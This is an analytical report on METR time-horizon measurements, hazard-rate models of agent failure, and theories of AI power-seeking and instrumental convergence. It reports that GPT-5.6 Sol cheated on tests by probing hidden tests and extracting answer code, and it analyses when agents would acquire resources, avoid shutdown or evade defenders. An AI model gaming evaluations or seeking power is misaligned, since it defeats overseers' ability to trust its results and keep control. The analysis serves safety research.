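METR mainly measures an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. The paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon of any agent had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

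METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it estimates an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate of the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The agent then attempts each task six times independently, reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR fits a curve to the scores.

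The curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β),

where t is the human time, T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. At t = T the fraction is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives (t/T)^β = 0.25, so the 80% horizon is T × 0.25^(1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR's two horizons were 59 minutes and 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first, which corresponds to a β of about 1.

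A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because an agent can do them in any order and failing one doesn't affect the others. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault.

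METR's human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week. A person who already knows the code would often be much quicker, so a task that METR rates at two hours may take that person far less time.

### Estimates for recent models

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) but doesn't take the 12 hours literally. She explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that METR often had to guess how long those take a person, and that the best models now solve most of the suite, leaving few tasks that could show where their limit lies.

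The interval is wide enough to change most decisions. If β is 1, an agent with a 5.3-hour horizon completes a 24-hour task 18% of the time, and one with a 66-hour horizon completes it 73% of the time.

It also makes the pace of progress hard to judge. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that this apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact, and quotes METR's David Rein, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

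In January, METR (2026) expanded its task suite to measure stronger models, raising the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model's 80% horizon should be steadier, since more of the tasks are around that length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads it from METR's chart as 4 hours.

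The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are also in dispute, because in June METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task Sol slipped code into its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treats the runs in which it cheated, and METR considers none of the values reliable. METR still concluded that Sol was not far above the other leading models.

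Cheating also makes it harder to measure how failures compound across steps. A model that gets the answer by cheating skips most of the work, so its success provides no evidence of how reliably it would have completed the steps.

A horizon also depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model often completes longer tasks with a better scaffold.

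METR has since widened its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next large update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and acknowledge in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks.

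Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities are still improving exponentially but results are weaker where the work needs judgment. METR's staff scored evaluations that models had designed and found none useful, although METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. The estimates for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Sol all come from the older suite.

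### Constant hazard and its revision

The 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but long plans also depend on its success rate at other lengths. In Ord's 2025 constant-hazard model, described earlier, the 50% horizon determines all of those rates, because the success rate halves each time the task lengthens by that amount.

Ord's hypothesis of a constant hazard predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which he considered within the noise. By eye, his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two. He found that people didn't fit the hypothesis. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

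Gus Hamilton then reanalysed the data with the Weibull curve, the one used earlier to compare a continuing agent with a series of fresh ones. Written in terms of the 50% horizon T, that curve is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^κ).

Hamilton estimated a shape κ below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. The estimates clustered around 0.6 and changed little over the years. Models improved because their hazard shrank by the same factor at every task length. For people, he found a shape of about 0.37.

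In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the correction. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better, but the shape parameter κ was significantly below 1 for every model. At κ = 0.6, the hazard is 24% lower at twice the length, and at κ = 0.37 it is 35% lower.

The table compares the curves for agents with the same 50% horizon. Its values are illustrative calculations. The last column uses METR's curve with β = 1.

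| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Shape 0.6 (agents) | Shape 0.37 (people) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 63% | 58% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 9% |

The revision raises the predicted success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. At ten times the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is about 65 times higher with a shape of 0.6 than with a constant hazard. The 99% horizon shrinks from about 1/70 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,160. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 99% horizon falls from about ten minutes to 37 seconds.

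Neither end of the table rests on much data. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord reports that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, since measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. Its results look wrong at the short end, though, where a shape of 0.37 gives a person with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds.

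Older results for agents give a similar hint. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites METR's 2025 finding that frontier models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than about four minutes. For a model with a 59-minute horizon, a shape parameter of 0.6 gives a success rate of 87% at four minutes, compared with 94% on METR's curve and 95% under a constant hazard. A planner who needs high reliability therefore shouldn't rely on either the 37-second or the ten-minute figure.

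Ord is still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A lower, more human-like shape would produce this pattern, but Hamilton's estimate of the model's shape was close to those for the other agents. Ord suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to resolve the discrepancy.

### Studies that report faster decline

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict the revision, because they conclude that success falls faster than it would if failures compounded at a constant rate.

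In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks, with 23,392 episodes across two scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, average success was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% on longer tasks of up to half an hour, 50.5% on tasks of half an hour to two hours, and 52.1% on tasks of more than two hours.

Khanal and colleagues tested for compounding by treating tasks in the third group as four times as long as those in the first. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so if failures compounded at a constant rate, it should have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the longer ones. It completed 22.2%. They conclude that success declines faster than geometrically, and attribute this to errors that persist, since an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to stick to it.

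But Qwen3 30B is one of only two models that did worse than this rule predicts. The other eight did better, some by a lot. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, was predicted to complete 29% but completed 62.6%. The comparison with the second group supports Khanal and colleagues a little more, because six of the ten models fell below the prediction there, though one only barely. The multiple of four also favors their conclusion, because every task in the third group takes a human at least six times as long as any in the first, and a larger multiple would lower the predictions further.

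Agents may also have failed long tasks for reasons other than errors, because Khanal and colleagues ended any episode in which the agent read more than 120,000 tokens. Their results suggest that longer tasks are also harder from the beginning. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short episodes and 25% of very long ones. Compounding over many steps wouldn't explain this difference unless the first subtask was much longer in the very long episodes.

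On the study's partial-credit scale, scores for software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores for document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls by the agent, but a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Human completion time is therefore a poor measure of plan length when the data mix both kinds of task.

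Mittal (2026) counted steps directly in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. Nine models attempted simple artificial tasks in 10,664 runs, and a program checked every answer. In the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of the run to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, meaning that the chance of failure at each step increases as a run continues.

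A fall in average accuracy at later steps may not mean that the hazard (the chance of a first error at each step) is rising, because the average includes runs that had already gone wrong. If each step has probability p of being correct when all earlier steps were, and one error spoils every later step, the share of runs still correct at step t is pᵗ, which falls steadily even though the hazard is constant. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after their first error, so at least part of the fall probably comes from errors made earlier in the run. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, but this is also weak evidence of a changing hazard, because under a constant hazard the first error in a failed run also comes, on average, before the midpoint.

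One of the tasks gives better evidence for a rising hazard. The agent had to follow a chain of links, and could see each link only after inspecting the one before. If the hazard were constant, the success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at eight.

| Model | Success at 8 steps | Squared | Success at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
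| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

All three fell faster than the constant-hazard rule allows. However, two smaller models did slightly better at 16 steps than at eight, and each value seems to be based on only about 15 runs. All the models are now old, and little of the work people give to agents resembles following links through an artificial chain.

Mittal also uses an average per-step reliability of 0.61 to project success on longer work, and gets 42% at eight steps and 24% at a hundred. These projections contradict the formula they come from, which gives 2% at eight steps and essentially zero at a hundred.

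Albayaydh and colleagues also conclude, from 27 papers, that failure compounds non-linearly with task length. This finding doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, because a constant chance of failure at each step would also produce a non-linear pattern. Chen and colleagues list whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open problem.

### Easy and hard tasks in one average

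A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a success rate that halves with every four hours of task length, and half are hard, with a success rate that halves with every hour. Both kinds have a constant hazard. In this invented example, the last column squares the average success rate from the row above to show what a constant hazard would predict.

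| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Predicted from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 50% | 67% | |
| 2 hours | 71% | 25% | 48% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 6% | 28% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 0.4% | 13% | 8% |

The average success rate falls more slowly than predicted every time. At eight hours, nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, so the average mostly reflects the low hazard of those tasks. A single curve fitted to the averages would show a falling hazard, even though no agent's hazard falls during any run.

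Ord described this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, before Hamilton's analysis, and also raised a version of it for people. METR fits a separate curve for each model but pools people of different ability into one human curve. This pooling can slow the human curve's decline in the same way, and may account for part of the gap between 0.6 and 0.37.

Tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty. METR examined GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Khanal and colleagues cite a similar pattern on a test of customer-service work, where GPT-4o completed 61% of tasks on a single attempt. It completed 25% of tasks eight times in a row, compared with the 2% expected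 if every task had a 61% chance of success.

This limits what retrying can achieve. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, at least one of six attempts will succeed 98% of the time. If it instead always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third and has a 50% chance on the rest, its first attempt still succeeds half the time, but six attempts raise that only to 66%.

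OpenAI's records of its own research work show the same slow decline in success on longer tasks outside a benchmark. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A constant hazard would square the first rate, giving 21% for the longer tasks, and a shape of 0.6 would give 31%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, where a constant hazard would have given 5%. But success also depended heavily on the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run trained models. Combining kinds of work with such different success rates could produce the slow decline by itself.

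Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs, described earlier, found no clear sign that the hazard falls as an agent works through a task. So the slower curve is a fair guide for tasks drawn from a suite like METR's when only their length is known, but it gives little reason to expect that the hazard has fallen by the time an agent is halfway through a particular long plan.

### A network with 32 counted steps

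The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated computer network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Agents completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs in one set of results and in 6 of 10 in another.

If the steps are alike, the per-step success probability is the 32nd root of the completion rate, which is 0.963 for the first set and 0.984 for the second. The number of complete runs doubled as the failure rate per step fell by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%. On a network of the same kind with 100 steps, the completion rates would be 2% and 20%.

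Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a per-step success rate p of 0.919 to 0.987. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is 26% to 88%, or 0.959 to 0.996 per step. The intervals overlap so much that the two sets of runs alone can't establish an improvement.

The steps also probably differ in difficulty. An agent that always completes 31 steps and has a 30% chance of completing the remaining one would also finish 3 runs in 10. Its success rate on a longer network would then depend on how many more of these hard steps the network contained. And since an agent may try a step several times within a run, the per-step success rate of 0.963 can be well above the chance that a single action works.

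### Opposition, losses and longer work

Test suites tend to use tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that agents did worse on its messier ones, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Lee notes that in real workplaces one task depends on another, the goal may change, and people can disagree about whether the work is finished.

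Naam uses data from inside AI companies to estimate how long a task agents can complete in real work. He finds that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear requests and faulty tools. He estimates that projections based on METR's scale overstate these lengths by factors of 41 and 33. Differences in experience could explain part of this gap, because METR times newcomers and the companies' own staff may be up to ten times quicker at the same work. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four.

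Ord notes that METR's tasks also involve no interaction with other agents, so nobody notices what the agent is doing and tries to stop it. An opponent can make later steps harder. Suppose an agent has a 0.984 chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps, but a defender notices it after step 16 and cuts the chance at each remaining step to 0.95. Its chance of completing the plan falls from 60% to 34%. A p measured without opponents is too high for any plan that takes money or access away from people who want to keep it.

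A failed run in these tests scores zero and does no lasting damage, because METR's six runs are independent of one another and Khanal and colleagues gave every episode a fresh copy of its files. Outside a test, an agent that fails may lose money or reveal its intentions. If a plan has a 50% chance of completion and failure would lose as much as success would gain, its expected value is zero even if its steps use no resources.

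The suites contain hardly any work that would take a person months. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times the 16 hours at which METR's older measurements become unreliable. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the chance of completing a month's work is 0.1% under a constant hazard, 6% with shape 0.6 and 9% on METR's curve. These figures come from extending each curve to task lengths for which the older suite had no useful data, and the highest is about 90 times the lowest.

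Human working time also leaves out time spent waiting. A plan to gather money this year and use it next year might take an agent only a few hours of work, but prices, passwords and laws can change in the meantime. A test that an agent finishes in one sitting can't measure the risk of such changes.

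## Acquiring resources first or pursuing the goal directly

An agent with a distant goal can pursue it directly with the means it already has, or it can first gather money, computing power, access or influence. Several writers on AI expect capable agents to gather resources first, almost whatever their goals are. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety, unless its designers were very careful. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend extra money on chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting more of both.

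Bostrom (2012) stated the claim in a general form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Under this thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals (things they want for their own sake) will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, preserving themselves and improving their technology.

### Having resources and trying to get them

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims that the thesis conflates: that having resources would help an agent achieve its goals, and that trying to get them is rational. He writes that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse by hoarding resources, since that would delay the delivery.

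Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the two claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. To illustrate the gap between them, he says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, so showing that agents will seek some resources doesn't show that they will seek enough to disempower humanity.

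A common reply is that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with only minor drawbacks. Gallow objects that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks minor already assumes something about its desires. This objection works for drawbacks such as time and effort, but less well for the chance of failure, because a more capable agent may have a higher chance of success at each step, whatever it wants.

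The argument for acquiring resources first is easiest to make when no step can fail. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent that acts in several separate regions of a universe and can move resources between them. The result of every action is certain, and the agent cares only about the final state, so delay doesn't matter. Extra resources give the agent more choices and never harm it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that, in a region it doesn't care about, the agent can take a "cheap lunch", a strategy that returns whatever resources it uses, without doing worse elsewhere. Their example is building solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. They conclude that such agents will tend to seize whatever resources they can use. The model leaves out the chance of failure at each step, which is a drawback of acquiring resources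 first.

### When acquisition pays

In an invented example, acquiring resources takes k = 15 steps and pursuing the goal takes n more. Each step succeeds with probability p = 0.95, and any failure ends the attempt. The agent therefore has about a 0.46 chance of acquiring the resources.

Suppose the resources multiply the prize by g and do nothing else. The direct plan has an expected prize of pⁿV. Acquiring first has an expected prize of pᵏ × pⁿ × gV, so it is better when

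g > 1/pᵏ.

For 15 steps, the multiplier has to exceed about 2.16. The length of the goal makes no difference, because the agent faces the same n risky steps either way. At p = 0.99, the multiplier only has to exceed 1.16. An agent that never fails should accept any multiplier above 1, as in the model without failure.

Resources can also make the later steps more reliable. If they raise the per-step success probability from p to q and leave the prize unchanged, acquiring first is better when pᵏqⁿ > pⁿ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

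n > k × ln p / (ln p − ln q).

If acquiring resources takes 15 steps and raises the per-step success probability from 0.95 to 0.98, acquiring them first improves the chance of success only when the goal needs more than about 25 further steps. For a 20-step goal, the direct plan succeeds with probability 0.36 and acquiring first with probability 0.31. For a 100-step goal, the probabilities are 0.006 and 0.061, so acquiring first makes success about ten times as likely.

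The risk of failure therefore counts both for and against acquiring resources first. The 15 extra steps multiply the chance of success by 0.46, however many steps the goal itself takes. But the resources make each of the goal's steps 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, times as likely to succeed, and these gains compound. They outweigh the risk of the extra steps only if the goal takes at least 25 steps.

When failure rates are small, acquiring resources first breaks even when the goal's length is roughly the length of the acquisition divided by the share of failures that the resources prevent. Going from 0.95 to 0.98 per step prevents 60% of failures, so a 15-step acquisition breaks even at about 15 / 0.6 = 25 steps. Even if the resources made every later step certain, the goal would have to be longer than the acquisition, so an agent shouldn't take 15 risky steps to protect a plan of ten equally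 risky ones. Resources that shorten the goal, for example by letting the agent hire somebody to do part of it, would likewise have to save more than 15 steps.

The approximate break-even length depends on the share of failures that the resources prevent, so it barely changes if the agent is more reliable overall. If p starts at 0.99 and the resources raise it to 0.996, they again prevent 60% of failures, and the break-even length is again about 25 steps. But for the 100-step goal, acquiring resources first now raises the chance of success from 37% to 58%, which is a smaller ratio than before but a gain of 21 percentage points instead of about 6.

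All these figures assume that gathering resources is no riskier per step than pursuing the goal, but opposition can make it riskier. If each acquisition step has only a 0.90 chance of success, the multiplier must exceed 4.9, or the goal must require at least 51 steps.

### Going back to the direct plan

So far a failed acquisition has also ruled out the goal. Often it doesn't, because an agent that applies for a grant and is turned down can still start work with what it has. If a is the chance of completing the acquisition and a failed attempt costs the agent nothing, its chance of reaching the goal becomes

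aqⁿ + (1 − a)pⁿ.

This is always higher than pⁿ, since q is higher than p. The table compares the three cases for the same numbers as before.

| Steps in the goal | Direct plan | Acquire first, any failure final | Acquire first, direct plan still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 42% | 83% |
| 20 | 36% | 31% | 50% |
| 50 | 8% | 17% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6.1% | 6.5% |

Being able to go back to the direct plan matters most for short goals. With a five-step goal, it makes acquiring resources first a modest improvement rather than a serious mistake. With a 100-step goal, it adds little because the direct plan would almost certainly fail anyway.

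Real cases probably lie between the last two columns. For the 20-step goal, acquiring resources first is better if more than about 26% of failed acquisitions leave the direct plan open. For the five-step goal, more than 85% must do so. An agent with a short goal therefore has a strong reason to skip acquisition if failing at it would rule out the direct plan, but only a weak reason if it could still use that plan afterward.

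If the direct plan remains available, acquiring resources first adds an average of about 12 steps to the pursuit of the 20-step goal and raises the chance of success by 14 percentage points. It is worth doing if the prize exceeds about 87 times the cost of a step. If failing to acquire the resources also brings a penalty, such as a fine or a loss of trust, the penalty must be less than about 27% of the prize for acquiring first to be worthwhile, even if steps are free.

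An agent with several goals may be able to gather money or computing power once and use it for all of them, which is why the argument usually concerns general resources and not tools for one job. But sharing the resources among ten goals doesn't help if a failed acquisition ends the agent's chances at all ten, because the 15 steps then multiply the expected total by the same 0.46.

### What Turner and colleagues prove

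The distinction between having resources and trying to get them leaves open how often acquiring them would be rational for an agent with unknown goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies this question mathematically, using a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total of these numbers, discounted by a factor γ per step.

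Their main example is a tiny world where the agent can first go left, go right or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. On the right, it can choose between two states and stay in either. The left also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best value the agent can achieve from there. They leave out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches one:

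power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value − reward for the current state).

If every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state on the right where the agent can either stay or move to the other right-hand state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

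They then prove that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. "Most" here means that if you reassign any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the action with more options as favour the action with fewer. For example, an agent whose highest reward is for being shut down will shut itself down, but if that reward swaps places with one on the right, the agent goes right. The proof requires that the futures available after the action with more options include a copy of those available after the other action, with the states relabelled.

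The proved result about options holds for any discount factor γ, but it isn't about money, computers or other agents. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to one, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. The restriction on γ makes sense because the benefits of resources come later. At γ = 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so with identically distributed rewards it is as likely to go left as right. At γ = 0.95, a 15-step delay is worthwhile only if it multiplies the reward by at least 2.16. At γ = 0.999, a multiplier of 1.02 is enough.

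Even an optimal agent that doesn't mind delay may choose an action that gives it less power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example at γ = 1 in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Numbers like these arise if one route keeps three final states open and a shorter route leads to two of the same three. An agent then has a reason to take the longer route only if it likes the third state best. The paper notes that seeking power can be "a detour" in the heading of the section that contains the proof.

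Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the conjecture about resources, because an agent might keep its options open by avoiding shutdown without taking anything from anyone. He also shows how much the result depends on counting states. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to make agents safe. But a sensible agent might treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including whether they will avoid shutdown.

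### Whether failure risk lowers the discount factor

An agent with a 5% chance of failing at each step can behave like a perfectly reliable one with a discount factor of 0.95. The comparison works for resources that only multiply the prize, where both agents need a multiplier of 2.16 before they will take the 15-step detour. Although 0.95 isn't very close to one, that alone doesn't show that the conjecture doesn't apply to unreliable agents.

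But the model can already account for failure through random transitions. An action can have a 95% chance of leading to the intended state and a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. Lowering γ to reflect the same 5% would count it twice. An "optimal" agent in this model makes the best choice given those probabilities, but that choice can still turn out badly. An agent with a γ of 0.999 can therefore fail at one step in twenty.

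The comparison also fails when resources make later steps more reliable. As with the preparatory step described earlier, acquiring them can be worth a detour for an agent that may actually fail, but not for one that is only impatient.

Failure risk makes the theorem harder to apply. If the route to the larger set of options can fail and the alternative is certain, the futures on the risky route no longer include an exact copy of the certain one. The theorem then gives no ranking, and which route is better depends on how bad failure is.

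In a simple case, an agent can either settle for one final state immediately or try to reach a junction where it can choose between two others. It doesn't mind delay, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the agent is certain to reach the junction, the better of the two states beats the first with probability 2/3. If it reaches the junction with probability a and gets 0 otherwise, the chance that trying is optimal falls to 2a/3. When each step succeeds with probability p = 0.95, that chance is 52% for a five-step route, 49% for six steps and 31% for fifteen.

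If failure instead leaves the agent in another state with an equally random reward, the chance that the 15-step route is optimal rises to 58%, since the agent usually has little to lose by trying. Most agents can therefore avoid a detour or take it at the same completion probability, depending on what happens after failure.

### Leaving less to chance

Gallow also starts from unknown desires, but studies which acts those desires would make rational rather than how many states an agent can reach. He assumes that an agent's desire for each possible outcome is an independent random draw. In a single choice between two acts, each is then equally likely to be the better one, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, a bias can appear. If the draws follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

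The expected value of an act is the average of how much the agent desires each possible outcome, weighted by probability. An average of several random numbers is less likely to be very high or very low than a single random number. An act with one certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best or worst option than an act with several possible outcomes.

Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its outcomes, adding them up and taking the square root. An act with a certain outcome scores 1, and an even gamble between two outcomes scores about 0.71. When choosing among two certain acts and one even gamble, all with different outcomes, the agent has a small bias toward certainty, picking each certain act about 35% of the time and the gamble about 30%.

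The bias toward predictable outcomes can't stand in for a preference for plans that are likely to work. A long acquisition plan may be less predictable because it can end in many ways, but a plan can also be predictable because it nearly always fails. If all failures lead to the same outcome, the direct plan for the 100-step goal scores 0.99 for predictability because it fails more than 99% of the time, while the 15-step acquisition scores only 0.71.

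Gallow doesn't treat it as a bias against resources. He says there is no simple connection between how much an act leaves to chance and whether it gains resources or protects the agent's life. An agent that improves its own intelligence might leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it would choose afterwards.

A single choice is also a poor model of acquisition, because agents acquire resources to improve their later choices. Gallow does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later when he considers sequences of choices. He distinguishes this bias from seeking power in any ordinary sense, and concludes that the biases together give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

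### Power as robustness

In the calculations above, resources that raise p help the agent cope when something goes wrong. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, take this ability to cope to be the kind of power that most agents with distant goals have reason to seek. They imagine two people travelling to an airport by bus, one of whom has money for a taxi. The money gives her more power only because it lets her change her plan if the bus breaks down.

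They distinguish this from control over resources that humans need, the kind of power that makes AI dangerous. An agent can often make its plans more robust without much of that control. In the opening of a chess game, a player controls the centre because that helps against many possible replies. Near the end, when few pieces remain, she can work out specific moves and go straight for checkmate. Someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home doesn't need a backup plan. These examples fit the break-even length, since extra reliability is worth little when only a few predictable steps remain.

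Which resources make a plan more robust also depends on the goal. Money helps with many goals, but not much with becoming a Catholic monk. Levinstein and Rushing describe a mathematician who would cross the street for an extra $10 million, because the money would help her keep working. She might still refuse a much longer acquisition, such as spending much of her life getting rich, because she would lose the time she wanted for proving theorems.

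An agent might also prefer to rely on other people's resources. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that an AI built to calculate the digits of π could want a healthy economy that keeps inventing and making better chips, instead of trying to seize the factories. They also describe circumstances that would favour seizing them, such as a human threat to the AI's survival or a need for huge amounts of a raw material that people use. They are undecided about how often AIs would seek dangerous control, but personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

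They allow some exceptions to the rule that agents with distant goals should seek robustness. For example, the value formula can also favour a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success.

### Near-absolute power

Gallow and Thorstad mostly find the existing arguments for power-seeking too weak. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to say precisely what is right about them. He represents an agent's situation by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A situation gives the agent more power if this set is larger. Like Gallow, he asks what an agent with randomly generated goals would choose, but he makes weaker assumptions about how those goals are generated.

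Tarsney defines "larger" in several ways. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If a situation expands the set of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can do at least a little better whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to doing this, but he warns that the comparison is idealised quite a bit, since real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others.

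These results compare situations that the agent can reach with certainty. Tarsney also considers an agent that must risk a bad outcome to reach the more powerful one. If more power would help with any goal, the agent will accept a small enough risk, and the limit depends on what it stands to gain. If the powerful position is worth 0.9, the present one 0.6 and the bad outcome 0, the agent should accept any risk below one third. At p = 0.95, it should therefore attempt an acquisition that takes seven steps but not one that takes eight.

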